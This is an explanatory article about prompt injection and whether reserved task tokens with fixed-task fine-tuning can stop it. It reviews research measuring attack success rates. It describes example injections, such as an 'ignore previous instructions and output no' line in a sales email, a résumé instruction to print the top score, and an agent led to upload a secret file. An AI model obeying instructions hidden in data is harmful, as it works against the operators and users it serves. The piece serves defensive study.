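# Task tokens that tell a language model to treat its input as data, and whether they can be spoofed

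## How instructions and data reach a language model in one sequence

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. When people use one to translate, summarise, classify or answer questions, it usually receives both an instruction ("translate this email") and the material it applies to (the email). The two arrive as one sequence, so the model may follow a sentence in the email that looks like an instruction. Security researchers call deliberately exploiting this weakness prompt injection. One proposed remedy is to give the model its task as a single reserved symbol, a task token, and train it to treat everything else as data. The main objection is that this symbol travels in the same channel as the data, as the control tones of the old telephone network did.

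### From an email to numbers and back

Suppose a company runs a service that translates its customers' emails into French. For each email, the service's software builds one string of text: the operator's instruction, then the email. A program called the tokenizer splits the string into tokens, the units of text that the model works on, which may be words, parts of words, spaces or punctuation marks. It then replaces each token with its identifier, the token's number in a fixed list of all possible tokens called the vocabulary. OpenAI's guide to the message format of its gpt-oss models includes a list of identifiers in which "2 + 2 = 4." becomes 17, 659, 220, 17, 314, 220, 19 and 13, with 17 representing the digit 2 both times.

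A language model receives text as token identifiers, not letters, and first replaces each identifier with an embedding, a list of numbers learned in training. *ASIDE* (2025) writes these embeddings as a matrix *E* with *V* rows and *d* columns, where *V* is the size of the vocabulary and *d* is the length of each embedding. In a standard model, identifier *i* always selects row *i*, so a token that occurs in both the operator's instruction and a customer's email has the same embedding in both places. The network also has information about each token's position, but position alone doesn't show where the token came from, because the fortieth token could belong to a long instruction or to an email that follows a short one. *ASIDE* proposes giving a token a different embedding when it occurs as data.

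From there the layers of the network combine the embeddings, each position drawing on the positions before it, and the last layer yields a probability for every entry in the vocabulary as the next token:

P(*x*ₙ₊₁ | *x*₁, *x*₂, …, *x*ₙ)

Software picks one entry, appends it to the sequence and runs the model again. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end of the reply. The tokenizer then converts the new identifiers into text, which gives the customer a French email. The instruction and the English email are both to the right of the bar in that expression, among *x*₁ to *x*ₙ, and neither has a separate slot.

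### Reserved tokens, chat templates and roles

Developers give the sequence some structure with reserved tokens, also called special tokens, which are vocabulary entries set aside for control purposes. They do not intend ordinary text to produce these tokens. The most common are boundary tokens, which mark where instructions, data or a speaker's turn begin or end. A chat template is a fixed pattern of boundary tokens that software wraps around messages before passing them to a model. Hugging Face maintains a software library that many developers use to run open models. Its *Chat templates* explains that a developer supplies a list of messages, each with a role and some content, and the template converts the list into a token sequence. The role labels the source of the text: "system" for standing directions, "user" for the person typing, "assistant" for the model's own replies, and "tool"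 for what comes back from a web search or another program.

In OpenAI's format the translation request, put in the simplest way, becomes the following sequence.

| What stands in the sequence | Kind of token | Identifier |
|---|---|---|
| A marker that opens a message | reserved | 200006 |
| The word "user" | ordinary | an ordinary number |
| A marker that ends the header and begins the content | reserved | 200008 |
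| "Translate this email into French:" | ordinary | several ordinary numbers |
| "Dear all, the Thursday meeting moves to Friday. Ana" | ordinary | several ordinary numbers |
| A marker that ends the message | reserved | 200007 |
| A marker that opens a message | reserved | 200006 |
| The word "assistant" | ordinary | 173781 |

A chat model only continues a sequence. The sequence it receives ends just after the opening of the assistant's message, and the model carries on from there. Hugging Face warns that without this opening, a model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it.

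The operator's words end in the fourth row and a stranger's email begins in the fifth, with no marker between them. An operator can separate them better by putting the instruction and the email in different messages with different roles, but a role label is itself only tokens in the sequence. In OpenAI's format, the label is an ordinary word that follows a reserved marker. Other formats differ. Hugging Face gives the example of Mistral-7B-Instruct and Zephyr-7B, which share a base model but use different control tokens. The tokens acquire their meaning in training, and a model performs far worse when given the wrong ones. A label affects the network only as every other token does, by changing the probabilities of what comes next.

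*Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) describes system instructions, user queries, retrieved web pages and the model's own reasoning as one continuous stream, which role tags divide into parts with different privileges. Developers want system text to outrank user text, and they want the model to use tool output but never obey it. OpenAI ranks the roles in its own format in the order system, developer, user, assistant, tool. Training aims to make models follow this order, but how closely a given model does so has to be tested.

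### An email that contains a command

If the email contains an instruction to abandon the translation and write something else, a model may translate the instruction into French, as a human translator would, or it may obey it. In a prompt injection attack, an attacker places an instruction in text supplied as data and gets the model to follow it. Willison (2022), a software developer, named the attack in *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, a post about examples that Riley Goodside had published the day before. Goodside had asked OpenAI's GPT-3 to translate a text into French, but the text contained an instruction to output a taunt instead, and the model did so. He then added a warning to his own instruction that the text might contain tricks, and the model output the taunt again.

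*StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an application that uses a model to decide whether an email is trying to sell something, yes or no. A sales email ends with an instruction to ignore previous instructions and output "no". If the model complies, the application treats the email as ordinary mail.

*Formalizing and Benchmarking Prompt Injection Attacks and Defenses* (Liu, Jia and colleagues, 2023) formally defines prompt injection attacks. The user has a target task, made up of an instruction *s* and data *x*. The application returns *f*(*s* ⊕ *x*), where *f* is the model and ⊕ denotes string concatenation. The attacker has an injected task with its own instruction *s*′ and data *x*′, and uses them to turn *x* into compromised data *x̃*. In the simplest version, *x̃* is *x* ⊕ *s*′ ⊕ *x*′. The attack succeeds if *f*(*s* ⊕ *x̃*) accomplishes the injected task instead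 of the target task.

By this definition, the injected task need not be harmful in itself, which separates prompt injection from jailbreaking. In a jailbreak, a user tries to get around the limits set by the model's provider, whereas prompt injection involves a third party who supplies data and works against the application's developer. For example, a job applicant might hide an instruction in a résumé to print the top score. Safety training would not teach a model to refuse that request, and Chen and colleagues conclude that such training cannot catch attacks of this kind.

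### Why instruction-tuned models are exposed

A model can mistake data for instructions even when no attacker is present. In *Can LLMs Separate Instructions From Data?*, Zverev, Abdelnabi and colleagues (2024) told ChatGPT-4o to translate sentences, then gave it a harmless question about the capital of England. The model answered the question in roughly 10% of attempts. That model is now old, and the figure doesn't indicate how often current models make this mistake.

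Part of the cause is how developers train these models. They first train a network to predict the next token over a huge body of text, which produces a base model. They then fine-tune it, which means training it further on examples of the behaviour they want. Fine-tuning on instructions paired with good responses is called instruction tuning, and it makes a model act on a request rather than merely continue the text. Chen and colleagues regard standard instruction tuning as a core contributor to the vulnerability, because it leads models to follow instructions anywhere in the input. The training that lets a model carry out the translation service's instruction also leads it to follow the command in the email.

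Zverev and colleagues point out that present models have no principled separation of active instructions from passive data. They tested nine models of the time with simple questions, each with a one-word answer that was unlikely to appear unless the model was answering the question. They placed each question once among the instructions and once in the data. Of the questions a model answered when they were among the instructions, the score is the share it left unanswered when they were in the data, so 100% would mean perfect separation. The scores ranged from 13.3% for Microsoft's Phi-3 to 73.2% for Google's small Gemma-2B. GPT-4 scored lower than GPT-3.5, and in two other families the larger or newer model also did worse. One plausible explanation is that a model better at following instructions also follows more of those it should ignore. Because none of the models had a dedicated mechanism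 for keeping instructions and data apart, the researchers had to use system messages for the instructions and user messages for the data.

### What a database does differently

Software engineers have already solved a similar problem with SQL, the language programs use to send commands to databases. If a program builds a command by pasting a visitor's input into a string, a visitor who types a fragment of SQL instead of a name can change the command. The standard remedy is the parameterised query. PostgreSQL's *Overview* of how programs communicate with that database describes the steps. The database first parses the text of the query, with gaps where the values will go, and stores the result as a prepared statement. It then binds the values to the gaps and executes the statement.

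The order protects the database. The parser has already fixed which part is the command before the visitor's input arrives, and nothing afterwards searches the input for more commands. The *SQL Injection Prevention Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a non-profit software security organization, gives the example of an attacker who enters a username with an extra SQL condition attached. The database looks for a user whose name is that entire string and presumably finds none. The guarantee covers every possible input, including attacks that nobody has thought of yet.

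In 2022, Willison hoped for a way to call a language model with the instruction as one parameter and the data as another. By April 2023 he had added a note that this looked extremely difficult, if not impossible, on the current architecture. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published by the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, David C argues that inside a model there is neither data nor instruction, "only ever 'next token'". He considers the comparison with databases dangerous because it encourages engineers to expect a complete fix. Chen and colleagues instead treat prompt injection as one more case of control and data sharing a string, and see an interface that accepts them separately as the natural answer.

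A two-part interface prevents developers from mixing instructions and data before the software receives them. If the software then combines them into one sequence for an ordinary model, however, as it does in the system that Chen and colleagues built, their separation from that point on depends on what the model has learned. This learned separation may be very reliable, but it still has a failure rate that someone has to measure against the available attacks, whereas a parser's separation holds by construction.

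### The attacker and the measure

Any such measurement needs a threat model, a statement of what the attacker can do. The attacker throughout is an outsider who writes some of the data, such as the email, a web page or a résumé. The attacker knows the chat template and may know the operator's exact instruction, but cannot edit the tokens that the operator places in the sequence or change the model's weights, the learned numbers that determine its behaviour. Chen and colleagues assume essentially the same attacker. In their own tests, Liu and colleagues assumed an attacker who knew neither the instruction nor which model was in use, though they add that a defence is more valuable if it withstands a better-informed attacker. Some attacks also require reading the weights, which anyone can do if the developer has published them. This access is a considerable advantage, so results obtained with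 it do not automatically apply to a model whose weights stay on a company's servers.

The usual measure is the attack success rate, the share of attempts in which the model does what the attacker wanted. Chen and colleagues applied each attack to 208 test items that combined an instruction with data. In most attacks, they inserted an order to print a fixed word at the end of the data, where it has the best chance of working. They then read every response that contained the word to exclude cases where the model had only mentioned it. An attack still counted as successful if the model also carried out the operator's task. Other experiments used different criteria for success. In a test with a software agent, Ye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only when the agent had uploaded a secret file to a remote server.

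An attack's success rate depends on both the attack and the model. On the same undefended Llama model, Chen and colleagues recorded 6% for a bare extra instruction and 97% for injections that an automated search had tuned to each item. A low rate may therefore mean a strong defence or a weak attack. The number of attempts also matters. If an attack fails on all 208 items, its true success rate on similar items could still be as high as about 1.4%, at the usual 95% confidence. At that rate, dozens of attacks could succeed each day on a service that handles thousands of emails daily.

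## One new token per task: the proposal and how such a model is built

In March 2026, a commenter on Hacker News, a discussion site for programmers, proposed replacing the written instruction with a single reserved token. The comment appeared in *"Disregard That" Attacks*, a thread that the user leontrolski (2026) opened on 25 March to discuss an article of the same name. *"Disregard that!" attacks* (2026) argues that nobody should share a model's context window, meaning everything the model receives as input, with people they don't trust. It also argues that sterner instructions only start an arms race between the operator and the attacker. The article recommends keeping untrusted text out, accepting the risk where little is at stake, having a person approve each action, or using the model to write ordinary code that someone reviews before running it.

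On 26 March a user called kouteiheika proposed fine-tuning, which is not on that list, as a way to "practically guarantee" that prompt injection fails. To make a model translate English into Klingon, for example, kouteiheika would add one new special token to the tokenizer, fine-tune the model with that token in front of every input, and then send the token in place of a written instruction. kouteiheika argued that prompt injection works because models are general-purpose, whereas a model that has learned a fixed task no longer needs to find its task in the text. The fine-tuned model loses some of its general abilities. kouteiheika offered only personal experience as evidence ("I've done this before myself, and it works"), without naming a model or reporting any attacks.

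Another user, martijnvds, then asked whether the token, as an in-band signal, would leave room for attacks like those of phone phreaks, who played the telephone network's own control tones down the line. kouteiheika conceded that in theory the task still travels in the same prompt as the data, but replied that "practically it pretty much stops becoming an in-band signal". According to kouteiheika, the operator can ensure that untrusted text never produces the token by having the tokenizer ignore it when processing untrusted input, which kouteiheika called trivial. Training then conditions the model to take its task only from the token and to treat the rest of the prompt only as data.

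The signal is still in-band by the usual definition, because the token and the email share one sequence. The reply's actual claim is that this does no harm if nobody else can send the signal and the model obeys no other signal. An engineer can check the first condition by inspecting the tokenizer. The second is a prediction about what training achieves, and the thread contains no measurements of it.

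Two other users had doubts about this. The article's author, who posts as calpaterson, pointed out that OpenAI trains a content policy into its models and people still get around it with prompts. The comparison is imperfect, because a chatbot still has to follow its users' instructions and a translation model does not. BoorishBears objected that the people most worried about prompt injection want a model that generalises and uses tools, which a fixed task rules out. kouteiheika had already called the method "situational" for this reason.

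### Earlier models that took their task from a token

Researchers had been using such tokens for years, though not for security. Johnson, Schuster and colleagues (2016), in *Google's Multilingual Neural Machine Translation System*, trained a single network to translate between many languages. They kept the architecture unchanged and put one artificial token at the start of each source sentence to indicate the target language. For example, they added a "to Spanish" token before "Hello, how are you?" when the training pair contained its Spanish translation. Google supported more than 100 languages at the time, so a separate model for each language pair could in theory have meant about 10,000 models.

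The shared model came close to models trained on a single language pair. In one run, it scored 24.97 from English to German on BLEU, a measure of overlap with reference translations, against 24.67 for the single-pair model. From English to French, it scored 36.84 against 38.95. A model trained on Portuguese–English and English–Spanish pairs could also translate from Portuguese to Spanish reasonably well, so the "to Spanish" token still worked on Portuguese sentences, which had never followed it in training.

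*CTRL* (Keskar, McCann and colleagues, 2019) applied the idea to text in general. The researchers trained a 1.63-billion-parameter model on 140 GB of text and began every training sequence with a control code for its source. Given the opening words "A knife", the model continues with a scream under the code for horror stories and with a star rating under the code for product reviews. A few codes set tasks, such as translation and question answering. Codes can also be combined. When the researchers used the code for a diet forum together with those for translation, the model wrote coherent translated lines that reflected both. A control code shifts the probabilities of all the text after it, and training determines whether the shift is strong enough for the code to work as a switch.

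OpenAI's speech recogniser Whisper also takes its task from tokens. In the translation and control-code models, the tokens were meant to make the output easy to control, not to serve as a defence. Those models also didn't start from instruction-tuned models, so their tokens didn't have to overcome a tendency to act on written requests, as a task token now does.

### Vocabulary, training pairs and loss

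Suppose the company with the email service wants one model to translate emails into French and to decide whether an email is a sales pitch. The developer first adds two entries to the vocabulary, one for each task. If the existing entries are numbered 0 to *V* − 1, the translation token *t*₁ becomes number *V* and the sales token *t*₂ becomes number *V* + 1. The service's own software places one of these numbers at the start of each sequence, and the tokenizer's settings must prevent the text of an email from producing either one.

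The embedding matrix *E* needs a row for each new entry, so it grows from *V* × *d* to (*V* + 2) × *d*. The developer can fill the new rows with random numbers or copy the embedding of a related word, and training then adjusts them. Some models, including Keskar and colleagues', also use this matrix to score candidates for the next token. In these models the new tokens become possible outputs, so the software should block them.

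The training data consist of pairs (*x*, *y*), where *x* is an input and *y* is the correct output for one of the tasks. For task *k* the developer builds the sequence *t*ₖ, *x*, *y*, usually with a boundary token to show where the output begins. Training then changes the model's numbers so as to reduce the loss:

*L* = − Σᵢ log *p*(*y*ᵢ | *t*ₖ, *x*, *y*₁, …, *y*ᵢ₋₁)

Here *y*ᵢ is the *i*-th token of the correct output, and *p* is the probability that the model gives it after the task token, the whole input and the earlier output tokens. If the model gives the next correct French token a probability of 0.9, that token adds about 0.1 to the loss. At a probability of 0.01, it adds 4.6. The sum covers only the output, so predicting the email does not lower the loss. Keskar and colleagues used a loss of the same form but summed it over all the text after the control code, because their model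 had to learn to write that text.

The formula does not distinguish instructions from data. The model has to learn the distinction from the training pairs, so some of the inputs must contain commands. For example, two models could translate ordinary emails equally well, while one translates any command in an email and the other follows it. If no training email contains a command, both models have the same loss on every example, and training does not favour the first. This changes if the training set includes an email that asks the reader to stop translating and write a poem, paired with a French translation of that request. The model that follows commands starts a poem and gives the French translation a low probability, so its loss is high and training pushes it towards translating.

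The commands should include requests for the model's other tasks. Under *t*₁, the model should translate an email that asks whether it is a sales pitch into French, and under *t*₂ it should still answer yes or no about whether an email is a sales pitch when that email asks for a French translation. It also helps to use the same emails under both tokens, so that the model can identify the task only from the token. If all the translation examples were business letters and all the sales examples were advertisements, the model could guess the task from the kind of text and learn little from the token.

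A task must also have a correct output for inputs of this kind. Translation qualifies because any sentence can be translated, and so does answering a yes-or-no question about an email. The scheme does not suit an assistant that should read a message and do whatever its sender reasonably asks, because the assistant's data are supposed to contain instructions.

### Training everything, an adapter or only the new embedding

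The developer still has to decide which of the model's parameters to train. Training all of them allows the most freedom, but it can damage abilities that the examples don't exercise. kouteiheika didn't specify a method, but the expected loss of general ability implies that training changes the model's weights and not just the token's embedding.

Training an adapter, a small set of extra weights inside a network that otherwise stays frozen, takes fewer resources. LoRA, a widely used kind, adds a small trainable correction to the existing weight matrices. One adapter can serve both tasks, but the model then still needs the token to tell them apart. If the developer trains a separate adapter for each task, the software sets the task outside the sequence by loading the right adapter, and the token becomes almost redundant.

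The narrowest choice is to train only the new embedding. Lester, Al-Rfou and Constant call this prompt tuning in *The Power of Scale for Parameter-Efficient Prompt Tuning* (2021). They froze Google's T5 models and trained a short sequence of new embeddings to place before the input, separately for each of the eight tasks in SuperGLUE, a test of language understanding. For the largest model, with 11 billion parameters, five embeddings contain 20,480 numbers, so a single task token would have 4,096. With 100 embeddings, prompt tuning the largest model worked as well as training all its weights. One embedding was enough for strong results at that size, but most of the smaller models needed more.

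Freezing the rest of the model sometimes helped with unfamiliar material. Lester and colleagues trained on questions about Wikipedia articles and then tested on textbooks, where prompt tuning scored 66.8 out of 100 and full training scored 54.3. Prompt tuning also scored higher on three of the other five question sets, but by much smaller margins. None of these texts were hostile. Frozen weights may be a disadvantage against a hostile email, because they retain the effects of instruction tuning, which the new embedding has to counteract each time.

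### What the token can do inside attention

Whichever numbers the developer trains, the task token influences later positions through attention, the operation by which one position in the sequence draws on others. Each layer of the network has several attention heads. At a given position, a head computes a score for every position it can draw on. It raises *e* to the power of each score and divides each result by the sum of the results, which produces weights that add up to 1. Each position also has a list of numbers called a value vector, and the head's output is the weighted average of these vectors.

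If the head gives the task token the weight *a*, then

output = *a* · *v*ₜₒₖₑₙ + (1 − *a*) · *m*

where *v*ₜₒₖₑₙ is the token's value vector and *m* is the mixture of the data's value vectors that the head would have produced without the token. Petrov, Torr and Bibi (2023), in *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?*, derive this equation for a trained vector in front of the input.

Suppose a head gives the task token a score of 4 and every data token a score of 0. Since *e*⁴ is about 54.6 and *e*⁰ is 1, the task token has a weight of 54.6 / 154.6, or 0.35, when the email has 100 tokens. When the email has 1,000 tokens, the weight falls to 54.6 / 1,054.6, or 0.05.

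| Data | Score of the task token | Weight of the task token |
|---|---|---|
| 100 tokens, each with score 0 | 4 | 0.35 |
| 1,000 tokens, each with score 0 | 4 | 0.05 |
| 1,000 tokens, each with score 0 | 6.3 | 0.35 |
| 99 tokens with score 0 and one with score 6 | 4 | 0.10 |

The data tokens' scores matter as well as their number. In the last row, a single data token with a score of 6 takes 72% of this head's attention and leaves the task token with 10%. The email's author chooses its words and so has some influence over their scores.

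These are invented scores for one head. A real model has many heads in many layers, and training can compensate for a long email by raising the token's score, as in the third row, reserving some heads for the token, or teaching later layers to respond strongly to a small *a* · *v*ₜₒₖₑₙ. But the formula doesn't guarantee the token any fixed share of attention. Wang, Chen and colleagues (*PrefixMemory-Tuning*, 2025) regard this competition as the main reason trained vectors in front of the input work poorly in modern models. When the input is long compared with those vectors, their contribution shrinks.

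Placing the token before the email does give it one protection. No position draws on later ones, so the model's internal states at the prompt's positions depend only on the prompt, as *A Categorical Atlas of Parameter-Efficient Fine-Tuning* (2026) proves layer by layer. The email therefore cannot alter the token's value vector in any layer. It can only affect how much weight later positions give to that vector and what they mix with it. This protection is lost if the developer puts the token after the email, or if the network reads in both directions, as the input half of T5 does, because the token then draws on the email too.

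### What a token can select but not teach

The equation also shows a limit on training the embedding alone. The token can scale down the data's mixture *m*, but it cannot change its proportions within that layer. If a head attends to a command far more than to the rest of the email, no task-token embedding can reverse that in the first layer. Petrov and colleagues studied this limit in prefix-tuning, a 2021 method that places trained vectors in front of the input at every layer. Prefix-tuning can do anything a trained input embedding can, so its limits also apply to a task token in a frozen model.

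They tested the consequences on very small networks. One had learned to sort ten digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Training all its weights further on descending order gave 85% accuracy on the new task. Training only a one-vector prefix gave 0%, because the frozen attention head still attended to the smallest digits first.

Another network had learned four tasks: sorting digits in ascending order, sorting them in descending order, adding one to each digit and adding two to each digit. Its inputs didn't indicate which task to do, so it did each about a quarter of the time. A prefix of just one vector could select a task, with accuracies between 90% and 98%. In a deeper network that had learned the same tasks, a longer prefix also produced ascending sorting followed by adding one, with 93% accuracy. It failed at counting how often each digit occurred, with 1% accuracy. A LoRA adapter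 with as many trainable parameters as the prefix reached 92% on that counting task in a four-layer network.

A large language model can already translate, so a new token can select that ability. It is less certain that the model can already translate a command without obeying it. If the frozen model does this reliably under some conditions, a good embedding for the token might recreate those conditions; otherwise, the weights have to change.

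Petrov and colleagues acknowledge that they worked mostly with toy problems, and they show that a prefix in one layer can alter the attention pattern of the next. Wang and colleagues found that prefixes change attention patterns considerably in full-sized models, so they reject the fixed pattern as the explanation for poor results. In their own comparison, however, prefix-tuning still did worse than LoRA on three classification tests. Other work also finds limits when the weights stay frozen. *Universality and Limitations of Prompt Tuning* (2023) proves that for a single-layer network, under certain assumptions, there are small sets of examples that no trained prompt can make it reproduce. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) describes a network that had learned to predict coins of every possible bias, and reports that a trained prompt could not optimally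 adapt it to a mixture of just two coins.

These limits apply when the weights are frozen. Training that also updates the weights can change the attention heads' scores for words in the email, and so teach the network to treat a command like any other sentence. This is a reason to train the weights, or at least an adapter, together with the token when building a defence.

### Three separate questions

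The exchange about phone phreaking combined several possible failures, and each calls for different evidence.

An attacker could send the same signal as the operator if an email sent for translation could make the number *V* + 1 appear in the sequence. Whether this is possible depends on the tokenizer and the software around it. An engineer can check this for a given system by examining the code, regardless of how well the model has learned its tasks.

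The token alone may not determine the task. Even if the tokenizer never lets *t*₁ or *t*₂ through, other text in an email might lead the model to write a poem instead of a translation. Training with this loss makes that less likely on inputs that resemble the training examples, but there is no such guarantee for other inputs. How often it happens can be measured only by attacking a trained model.

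Hostile data could still make the model do its task badly. The sender of a sales email might get the answer "no" by making the email look like a delivery notice, even though the model would still be carrying out the task that *t*₂ sets. A rule about where instructions come from cannot prevent this, because the email has to influence the answer. Restricting the model to "yes" and "no" doesn't help either, since the attacker wants one of those two answers.

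## What training on a fixed task does to injected instructions

kouteiheika predicted that a model trained on a fixed task would obey no signal except its task token. Since 2023, researchers have attacked several close relatives of the design. Fixed-task training makes injected commands far less likely to work, but later tests still found commands that got through.

### A separate model for each task

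In *Jatmo*, Piet, Alrashed and colleagues (2023) went further than using a task token and removed the task from the input. They reasoned that models learn to follow instructions during instruction tuning, so a base model fine-tuned on a single task should treat a command in its data as more text to process. For each task, they fine-tuned a separate copy of davinci-002, an OpenAI base model, which then received only the data.

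The training inputs, such as customer reviews, came from a public dataset. GPT-3.5-Turbo, an instruction-tuned model, carried out a written instruction on each input to produce an output. The training pairs contained only the input and the output, without the instruction. GPT-3.5 is open to prompt injection, but at this stage it processed only harmless text. At most 400 pairs per task were enough. In a variant with a single real input, GPT-4 generated 800 more like it, and the resulting models reached 96% of GPT-3.5's quality.

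Because the training inputs were harmless, these models were never rewarded for summarising a command instead of obeying it. The defence therefore depended on the base model not already tending to obey commands in its input.

The seven tasks were summarising code, product reviews and news articles, translating English into French, judging whether a review was positive, detecting toxic comments, and rating how similar two sentences were. For each task, Piet and colleagues used 13 injections that ordered the model to print a fixed word. Ten came from a public prompt-injection competition, and the researchers wrote the other three. They inserted each one at the start of the data, at a random point in the middle and at the end, and recorded the success rate of the best injection at each position.

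The best injections succeeded on average 87% of the time against GPT-3.5 with a written instruction and less than 0.5% of the time against the Jatmo models. No injection succeeded against the Jatmo models in 18 of the 20 tested combinations of task and injection position. The exceptions were review summaries with the injection at the end (2%) and news summaries with it at the start (1%). The injection that worked on the reviews was much longer than the rest of the input.

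Quality was at most 2% lower than GPT-3.5's. For the four tasks that produce free text, however, GPT-3.5 both wrote the training outputs and graded the results, which probably favours models that imitate it. The translation model was also unstable when sampled with the usual amount of randomness. Piet and colleagues suspect that its new training conflicted with the base model's tendency to continue the text.

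An attack counted as successful only if the output contained the fixed word and nothing else. This rule seems to have missed few partial successes, since a manual check of 3,900 attacks on the news model found four. A bigger limitation is that Piet and colleagues selected the attacks for their success against GPT-3.5, and nobody had searched for inputs that worked on the Jatmo models in particular.

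### Later attacks and the trouble with base models

Suri and McCrae (2025), in *Securing Large Language Models (LLMs) from Prompt Injection Attacks*, applied the Jatmo recipe to three small open models and attacked them more systematically. They trained each model to summarise sets of three beauty-product reviews, using 1,500 pairs and a LoRA adapter. They then generated 144 injections with a modified version of HouYi, a program that recombines and varies injection prompts. Half of the injections told the model to add a fixed word to the end of its output, and half asked for the current date.

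| Model trained to summarise reviews | Added the fixed word | Gave a date | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 1.5, 0.5 billion parameters | 14% | 6% | 10% |
| Qwen 1.5, 4 billion parameters | 26% | 24% | 25% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 17% | 6% | 11% |
| GPT-3.5-Turbo, already instruction-tuned | 100% | 100% | 100% |

These rates are much higher than Jatmo's, but the two are only loosely comparable. A model that wrote a proper summary and then added the word counted as compromised here, whereas Piet and colleagues would have counted the same output as a failed attack. The automatic check for dates could also have picked up a date from a review. With 72 prompts per attack type, the differences between the small models are uncertain. But some failures were clear departures from the task. Words associated with programming sometimes made a model write code instead of a summary, and commands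 in other languages occasionally worked as well.

The last row is the most relevant to the proposal by kouteiheika, who doesn't say whether to start from a base model or an instruction-tuned one. Piet and colleagues expected that fine-tuning an instruction-tuned model on one task would not prevent injection. Suri and McCrae gave GPT-3.5 the same narrow training as the other models, and it still followed every command. But its training data contained no commands, so the result doesn't rule out a defence whose training examples include them.

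Starting from a base model is also less safe than Piet and colleagues assumed. In *Instruction Following without Instruction Tuning*, Hewitt, Liu and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned base models on one narrow kind of output and then gave them general requests. An automatic judge compared their answers with those of an instruction-tuned version of the same model, so a win rate of 50% would mean equal quality. Llama 2 with 7 billion parameters won 2% of these comparisons before fine-tuning, 23% after training only on poems, and 24% after training only on school mathematics problems. Training on chess games left it at 2%.

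Hewitt and colleagues argue that pretraining already links instructions to suitable responses. In 80% of cases, the pretrained Llama 2 gave the right response to an instruction a higher probability than a response to some other instruction, slightly more often than the instruction-tuned version did. Almost any fine-tuning that makes responses of that general kind more likely can then get the model to follow instructions. *Non-instructional Fine-tuning* (2024) also reports that Llama and Mistral models followed instructions after training on data without instructions.

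This experiment did not test prompt injection, because the request was the whole input rather than text inside an email or review. Still, it undermines the premise that a base model trained on one task has never learned to follow instructions. Hewitt and colleagues add that developers increasingly mix instruction data into pretraining, so they repeated the experiment on OLMo, whose makers had not intentionally done this, and reached similar conclusions. A company that picks a recent base model may start with more instruction-following ability than davinci-002 had.

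### Translators that answer the question

Machine translation has a larger set of specialised systems, many of them built without security in mind. Two studies tested whether such systems translate a question or answer it when the text tells them to answer.

Sun and Miceli-Barone (2024), in *Scaling Behavior of Machine Translation with Large Language Models*, tested general models that received a written instruction or an example translation. Before each of 817 factual questions, they put a command to answer the question instead of translating it. They then measured the share of outputs that ended in a question mark, because a correct translation of a question normally does.

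Larger models sometimes did worse. When translating from English into German or French, the GPT-3 and InstructGPT models did best at intermediate sizes, and the score dropped sharply at the largest size of 175 billion parameters. Two later OpenAI models of the same size reversed the drop. When translating into English, Llama 2 also got worse with size if the prompt contained only an instruction, but adding one example translation mostly removed that trend. Averaged over all the models, 49% of outputs passed the test when the attack was in English and had to be translated into German, and 63% passed when it was in German and had to be translated into English. Sun and Miceli-Barone suggest that a command distracts a model more when it is written in the language the model knows best.

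The evidence on dedicated systems comes from Miceli-Barone and Sun's follow-up, *A test suite of prompt injection attacks for LLM-based machine translation* (2024). They attacked the entries to that year's WMT competition, an annual comparison of translation systems. Some entries were language models fine-tuned for translation, and others used different architectures. The organisers also added commercial online services and general language models prompted with four example translations. GPT-4o mini judged whether each output was a translation, an answer or something else. The table gives the results for the plain command to answer.

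| Type of system | Judged an answer, without attack | Judged an answer, under attack | Ends in a question mark, under attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| General language models | 6% | 46% | 62% |
| Language models fine-tuned for translation | 6% | 26% | 95% |
| Other translation architectures | 6% | 22% | 72% |
| Online services | 7% | 14% | 94% |

Fine-tuned translators did better than general models on both measures, but how much better depends on the measure. The judge classed 26% of the fine-tuned models' outputs as answers, but only 5% of outputs lacked a question mark at the end. Since few answers to factual questions end in a question mark, the judge probably counted many translations as answers. It may have made the same mistake with the 6% of outputs it classed as answers when there was no attack. The true rate for the plain command could therefore be much closer to 5% than to 26%.

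A more elaborate attack supplied a finished translation first and then posed the question as a new task. This reduced the fine-tuned models' advantage, with the judge classing 31% of their outputs as answers, compared with 39% for the general models. The groups differ in their underlying models and in how the organisers prompted them, so fine-tuning may not explain the whole difference. Neither study tested a single dedicated design at several sizes, so the effect of size on specialised translators remains unknown.

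Suri and McCrae concluded that models that write better summaries are easier to hijack, but they tested only a handful of models, and they scored GPT-3.5 against reference summaries it had written itself. The WMT systems showed a weak trend in the opposite direction, with better translators resisting hijacking slightly more often. Neither result gives developers a good reason to accept poor translations for the sake of security.

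A case from Google Translate is harder to interpret. Google moved the service to its Gemini models in late 2025, according to The Decoder's *The new Gemini-based Google Translate can be hacked with simple words*. In February 2026, a post on the forum LessWrong, *prompt injection in google translate reveals base model*, reported that the service sometimes answered a Chinese question when an English note below it asked for an answer. The injection worked about half the time on one of the test questions, and several readers could not reproduce the behaviour at all. Android Authority's *People are getting Google Translate to chat instead of translate* (2026) reported that switching to the older Classic mode avoided it. The post's author did not know whether Google had fine-tuned the model for translation or only instructed it to translate, so the case shows that a translation product can be redirected,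 but not whether fixed-task training had failed.

### Shortcuts behind a good score

A model can do well on fixed tasks without relying on the signal that is supposed to tell it which task to do. In *The Illusion of Role Separation*, Wang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) studied this in models that should take instructions from the system message and treat the user message as data. They fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 on about 2,300 examples with 50 different system instructions. Each user message could be read as either data or a request. For example, when the system message asked the model to classify a question, the correct response was a label, not an answer.

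Although the training contained no attacks, the share of attacks that the model handled correctly rose from 10% to 90% on one test set. But the model still followed some simple injected requests, including one to check the grammar of a sentence, a task much like those in its training instructions. Wang and colleagues then swapped the contents of the system and user messages. A model that relied on the role labels should have changed its output, because the text that had been data was now labeled as the instruction. The output stayed largely the same, because the model had learned to carry out certain kinds of task wherever they appeared.

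Adding swapped examples to the training data raised correct responses from 33% to 96% on one harder set of attacks and from 33% to 72% on another. But the retrained model had a second shortcut, favouring whatever came first. It resisted a test attack every time when the main instruction opened the system message, but less than half the time when general remarks such as "You are an AI assistant" came before it. Inserting nearly empty tokens had a similar effect, as did changing only the position numbers that the network received. Wang and colleagues also reduced this shortcut with more varied training data, but they expect each such repair to leave other shortcuts undiscovered.

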